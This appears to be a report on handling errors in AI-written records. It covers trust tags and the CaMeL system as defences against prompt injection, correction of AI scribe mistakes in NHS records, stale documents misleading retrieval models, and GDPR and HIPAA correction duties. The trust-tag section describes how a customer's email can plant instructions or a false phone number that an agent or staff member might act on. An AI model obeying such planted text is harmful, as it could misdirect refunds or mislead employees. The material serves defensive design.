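An organisation can test the label with the seeded errors it uses to test reviewers. It would give staff copies of closed cases containing these errors, half with the label and half without, and count how many people open the source and catch the error. If 40% catch it without the label, the test needs about 170 readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. The organisation should also count how often staff reject correct statements, since a label that makes people doubt everything would also increase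 the number of errors caught.

### Trust tags for machine readers

A model that later reads the record needs different information from a human reader. An AI label doesn't reliably indicate the risk of prompt injection, because an attacker's email may be entirely human-written, and an AI summary of verified device data may be safe to act on. A trust tag records whether an untrusted outsider could have influenced the text.

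The usual rule is that a new piece of text gets the lowest trust level of anything that went into it:

trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …)

Suppose a model summarises a ticket using the company's device records, which have high trust, and a customer's email, which has low trust. The record system stores the summary with a low-trust tag. When another agent reads the summary a month later, the software lets it answer questions about the ticket but blocks it from changing a refund account or sending email based on that text. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the agent noticing an attack.

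Without the tag, a later model would have no reason to treat the customer's words differently from a colleague's, so the tag has to stay with the text when it is stored or reworded. A person can raise the trust level of a single value, for example by confirming a phone number with the customer, but tidying the grammar shouldn't raise it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of this kind, called CaMeL. One model plans the work from the user's request without seeing any untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software tracks where each value came from and blocks actions that break the organisation's rules. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It used nearly three times as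 many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

Seven percentage points is a modest loss for an agent that can move money. But CaMeL tracks values during a single task. Tags in a shared record have to last for years and stay attached through exports, summaries and pasting, and CaMeL's test did not cover those conditions.

Over time, low-trust tags also tend to spread to everything. Suppose 5% of entries have a low-trust tag and each summary draws on ten entries chosen at random. The share of summaries that receive the tag is:

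1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If another model then summarises ten of those summaries, the chance of a low-trust tag is over 99%. The software then either blocks nearly everything or asks for approval so often that staff stop reading the requests. In a support system, where most tickets begin with a customer's message, this would happen sooner.

Tagging individual fields slows the spread of low-trust marks. If only the description in a ticket has low trust, an agent can still act on the device number that came from the company's inventory. HL7's standard record format can label single values this way, although its AIAST label records AI involvement rather than trust.

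Trust tags restrict what software does, so they don't stop planted text from reaching a person. An employee can still read a planted phone number in a correctly tagged summary and dial it. So the screen has to show the low-trust tag beside the number, in words the employee understands, such as "from the customer's email, not confirmed".

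## Correcting an entry that others have already used

A warning beside a phone number won't stop everyone from dialling it, and a doctor may act on a wrong dose before anyone doubts it. By then, someone has to correct the original entry, check other notes for copies of it, and find out what people did because of it.

### How long errors last

Patients are often the first to notice a mistake. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. A patient's scan result was "null demyelination", but an AI scribe left out "null" and so recorded that the patient had a form of nerve damage. According to a Guardian report quoted in the forum thread *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), the hospital corrected the error only after the patient queried it. The patient was a health professional,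 which probably made the missing word easier to spot.

Nolan reports that the London man with the false diabetes diagnosis traced it to the AI-written entry by requesting his full record. There is no published figure for the time between filing and correction in either case.

MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* (2026) describes a physician assistant who was on medical leave with a serious illness and needed short-term disability benefits. AI-written notes from their own appointments gave wrong dates for when symptoms began and recorded new problems as long-standing ones. Other clinicians then copied the errors into their notes. The patient wrote that the record was under scrutiny and that the errors were "creating so many hurdles". The account comes from a single Reddit post, and MDLinx does not report seeing the notes or learning how the claim ended. But it shows a harm that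 a purely clinical review could miss. Someone assessing a claim could mistake several notes with the same wrong date for independent confirmation, even if they all repeat one error.

Correcting a record was already difficult before AI scribes. Healthwatch England's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 1,800 adults in which 23% had noticed errors or gaps in their medical records, though it's unclear how many got them corrected. Healthwatch RBKC's *Inaccurate NHS records are putting patients at risk, says Healthwatch England* (2025) reports that some people chased their GP or hospital several times and still found the same information in their records. Healthwatch Redbridge's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) describes a patient who showed hospital letters to staff at three care homes. The staff kept relying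 on outdated GP records and answered, "we can only put down what your GP records say".

An NHS error that did not involve AI went undisclosed for about 17 years. From 2008, some GP practices did not fully complete patients' registrations, so the patients' details never reached the screening systems. By the time NHS England disclosed this in March 2025, 5,261 people had missed invitations, according to Digital Health's *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* (2025). The false diabetes diagnosis produced a letter that a patient could question, but these patients received no letter, so they had no reason to suspect a mistake.

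NHS England completed the missing data. SSLMCs, a group of local medical committees, told GPs that NHS England was also contacting every affected patient, and that these patients could have screening even if they had passed the usual age limit.

### The procedure, with a wrong dose as an example

Suppose a doctor tells a patient on 3 March to take 15 mg of prednisolone, a steroid, once a day. The AI scribe transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", and the doctor signs the note. Over the next three weeks, one colleague pastes the sentence into a second note and another retypes it in a third. A referral letter to a hospital gives the dose in different words, and an AI summary describes the patient as being on high-dose steroids. On 24 March, a pharmacist notices that the original prescription was for 15 mg.

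| Step | What staff do in this case |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the error against the source | Check the prescription, the recording if it still exists, and what the patient actually takes |
| 2. Stop further reuse | Put a warning on the note and block AI tools from reading it |
| 3. Amend visibly | Put the right dose at the top and keep the original text below it |
| 4. Find copies and derived text | Trace and correct the two notes, the letter and the summary |
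| 5. Notify those who relied on it | Tell the hospital, the colleagues who read the dose, and the patient |
| 6. Check what they did | Look for prescriptions, tests and decisions based on 50 mg |
| 7. Repair the write path | Have the software compare each dose in a draft with the prescription |

Staff should stop reuse of the entry before tracing its copies, because colleagues and software may otherwise make new ones during the search. If the dose could cause immediate harm, staff should also immediately phone whoever is treating the patient, without waiting for step 5.

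The amendment could read: "Correction, 24 March: the prednisolone dose is 15 mg once a day. From 3 to 24 March, this note wrongly gave 50 mg." Readers can tell from the dates whether they saw the wrong version. Keeping the original matters because a doctor who acted on it may have to explain the decision, and nobody can judge that decision fairly without knowing what the doctor read.

Checking what people did based on the entry can take longer than correcting it. If a colleague renewed the prescription at 50 mg, the patient may have been taking that dose for weeks. Cutting a high steroid dose suddenly can be dangerous, so a doctor would have to plan the reduction. The hospital may also have ordered tests that the patient doesn't need.

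The last step should include searching other patients' notes for the same mistake. A scribe that confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" may also confuse "thirteen" with "thirty". Staff can check the doses it has written since its last update against the prescriptions, and add this kind of error to the tests they give reviewers.

### Finding the copies

An exact search for the original sentence finds only the note into which a colleague pasted it. Near-duplicate search allows small differences. One simple version divides the number of different words that two sentences share by the number of different words in the two combined:

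similarity = shared words ÷ all words

The table compares the original seven-word sentence, "Takes prednisolone 50 mg once a day", with the later texts and a correct sentence from elsewhere in the record.

| Text | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Second note: "Takes prednisolone 50 mg once a day" | 7 ÷ 7 | 1.00 |
| Third note: "Takes prednisolone 50 mg once daily" | 5 ÷ 8 | 0.63 |
| Letter: "She is on fifty milligrams of prednisolone each morning" | 1 ÷ 15 | 0.07 |
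| AI summary: "Patient on high-dose steroids" | 0 ÷ 11 | 0.00 |
| Correct entry: "Takes prednisolone 15 mg once a day" | 6 ÷ 8 | 0.75 |

In a text-matching search, the correct entry scores higher than the retyped error because it differs from the original entry by only one word. The letter and the summary paraphrase the error and share almost no words with the original, so the search would miss them at any useful threshold.

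Searching by meaning would probably find the letter, but it can also return text that says something different. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A system that scores similarity of meaning rates the two versions as almost equally good matches for a question about the policy. A person therefore has to read the results, which is manageable for one patient. Staff can search for the drug, its brand names and the word "steroid", and read every match dated 3 March or later.

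A faulty knowledge article may have influenced hundreds of tickets. Access logs can help staff find them by showing which people and programs opened the article while it was wrong. The logs give staff a list of people to ask, but opening the article doesn't prove that someone used it, and the logs won't include people who got the information from a printout or a phone call. If the system keeps source links, staff can also search for every entry that cites the article.

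Each copy then needs its own search. The hospital that received the letter may have put the dose into its own notes, and someone who read only those notes won't appear in the GP practice's logs. The search can stop when a round finds nothing new.

Staff should correct all the sources, then regenerate any text derived from them. If the third note is still wrong when they regenerate the AI summary, the new summary may repeat the error. They should also make sure the old summary isn't part of the tool's input. They can then compare the two summaries to see what the wrong dose had changed, although some differences will be chance variations in wording.

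### Search tools that keep using the old version

An assistant usually searches an index, a separate copy of the documents that makes searching faster. Correcting a document doesn't change what the assistant finds until the index changes too. In a test described in *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026), new entries reached the index in 0.9 seconds on average, but one of the 40 ranked 12th in the search results, outside the top ten that counted as found. A correction filed as a separate document could likewise be in the index but rank too low for the assistant to see it.

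That test covered only new entries. No published study appears to have measured how long workplace assistants keep using an entry's original text after someone deletes or amends it, but an organisation can test its own assistant. Staff file a harmless entry containing an invented phrase, check that the assistant can find it, then delete the entry and keep asking about it until the phrase stops appearing in the answers. They should repeat the test with an entry that they amend rather than delete.

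If the old version does reach the model, it can cause many wrong answers. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models outdated documents on questions the models had answered correctly without help. A single document made a Llama model wrong on 30% of these questions and a Qwen model wrong on 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%, and workplace assistants often have such instructions. GPT-5.5, a more recent model, gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

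Showing the models the relevant dates helped only a little. But adding a statement of when the old advice had stopped applying led the two largest models tested to switch to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. Smaller models improved less. An amended entry should therefore state explicitly that the old text no longer applies and when it stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues tested advice that had once been correct, so the result may not fully apply to a dose that was wrong from the start.

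Ranking newer documents higher reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Copying can undermine this ranking in a shared record. If someone pastes the 50 mg dose into a new note on 30 March, the error will look more recent than the correction of 24 March.

Removing withdrawn text before the search is safer than relying on the model to ignore it. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) describes a system that stores facts separately, tracks whether each is still valid, and filters out invalid ones before ranking the rest. The system reduced the rate of conflicting information by 55% compared with ordinary retrieval. For the wrong dose, this means keeping the original text visible to staff but removing it from the index that AI tools search.

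Some systems also save a model's processed version of a set of documents so it doesn't have to reread them for every question. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, supplied corrections alongside such saved versions. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used a realistic correction only about a third of the time. It used over nine in ten corrections that named the question they answered, but only one in ten that gave a labelled value without naming the question. "This patient's prednisolone dose is 15 mg" should therefore work better than "Corrected value: 15 mg".

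The model accepted false corrections that named the question almost as readily as true ones, so only authorised staff should be able to add corrections. Most of the results come from one small 2024 model. Shepard recommends rebuilding the saved version whenever the underlying information changes, and using corrections only until the rebuild is done.

### People who remember the old version

People also keep using information after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect. In a classic experiment, participants read a series of statements about a warehouse fire. An early statement implied that carelessly stored materials caused the fire, and a later one corrected this. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* explains that such misinformation can still affect people's reasoning even if they remember the correction or were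 warned about the effect beforehand.

Corrections help, but readers who saw the false claim typically remain less accurate than a control group that never saw it, according to *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*. But in an experiment in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, only negative misinformation kept some influence after correction; positive misinformation did not. The corrections worked equally well on both, but the negative misinformation had a stronger initial effect. If case files work the same way, a false warning of suicidal ideation may affect how staff see someone long after it is removed.

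These experiments did not test professionals correcting a record, and a clinician may find a wrong dose easier to discard than a story about a fire. Still, asking colleagues whether the error influenced them is a weak check, because they may not know. For an important decision, someone who never saw the wrong entry should review the corrected record and decide independently. If their decision differs from that of colleagues who saw the error, staff should find out why.

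### Legal duties and their gaps

In the EU, the main duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay". Article 18 lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data restrict its use while the organisation checks it. The organisation can still store the data, but needs the person's consent or one of a few other grounds to do anything else with it. This gives patients a legal way to demand step 2.

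Under Article 19, the organisation must tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The GP practice in the example would normally have to tell the hospital that received the letter. The exception weakens the incentive to keep good logs, because an organisation with poor logs can more easily argue that finding the recipients would take too much effort.

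Colleagues may fall outside this duty. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that employees who handle data on their employer's instructions are not "recipients" under Article 15, which covers people's access to their data. The court wasn't ruling on Article 19, but that article uses the same term, so it probably doesn't require a hospital to notify its own nurse who gave the wrong dose.

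US patients can ask for amendments under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a hospital or other covered organisation 60 days to act on a request, with one possible 30-day extension. During that time, a patient could take up to 90 wrong doses of a once-daily drug. The organisation can refuse to amend information it didn't create, unless the patient gives a reasonable basis to believe that the originator is no longer available, so patients should usually start with the clinic that made the error.

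If the organisation accepts the request, it must at least identify the affected records and attach or link the amendment. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, also requires it to make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names and anyone it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient. Another covered organisation that receives this notice must amend its own records. As Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* sets out, contracts with suppliers that handle patient data must require them to incorporate amendments too. These suppliers can include the company behind an AI scribe.

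These amendment duties begin with a patient's request, so they don't directly cover an error the hospital discovers itself. Patients may also struggle to find out where the wrong information went. They can ask for a list of disclosures from the past six years, but the list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, which are the main ways a wrong dose would spread.

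Neither the GDPR articles nor the HIPAA amendment rule requires people who receive a correction to review what they have already done. The hospital could correct its copy of the letter and never check whether a doctor had changed the patient's treatment because of the error. These rules also don't cover a bad repair instruction in a support ticket unless it contains personal data. Organisations have to write those duties into their own procedures and make a named person responsible for confirming that each affected decision has been reviewed.
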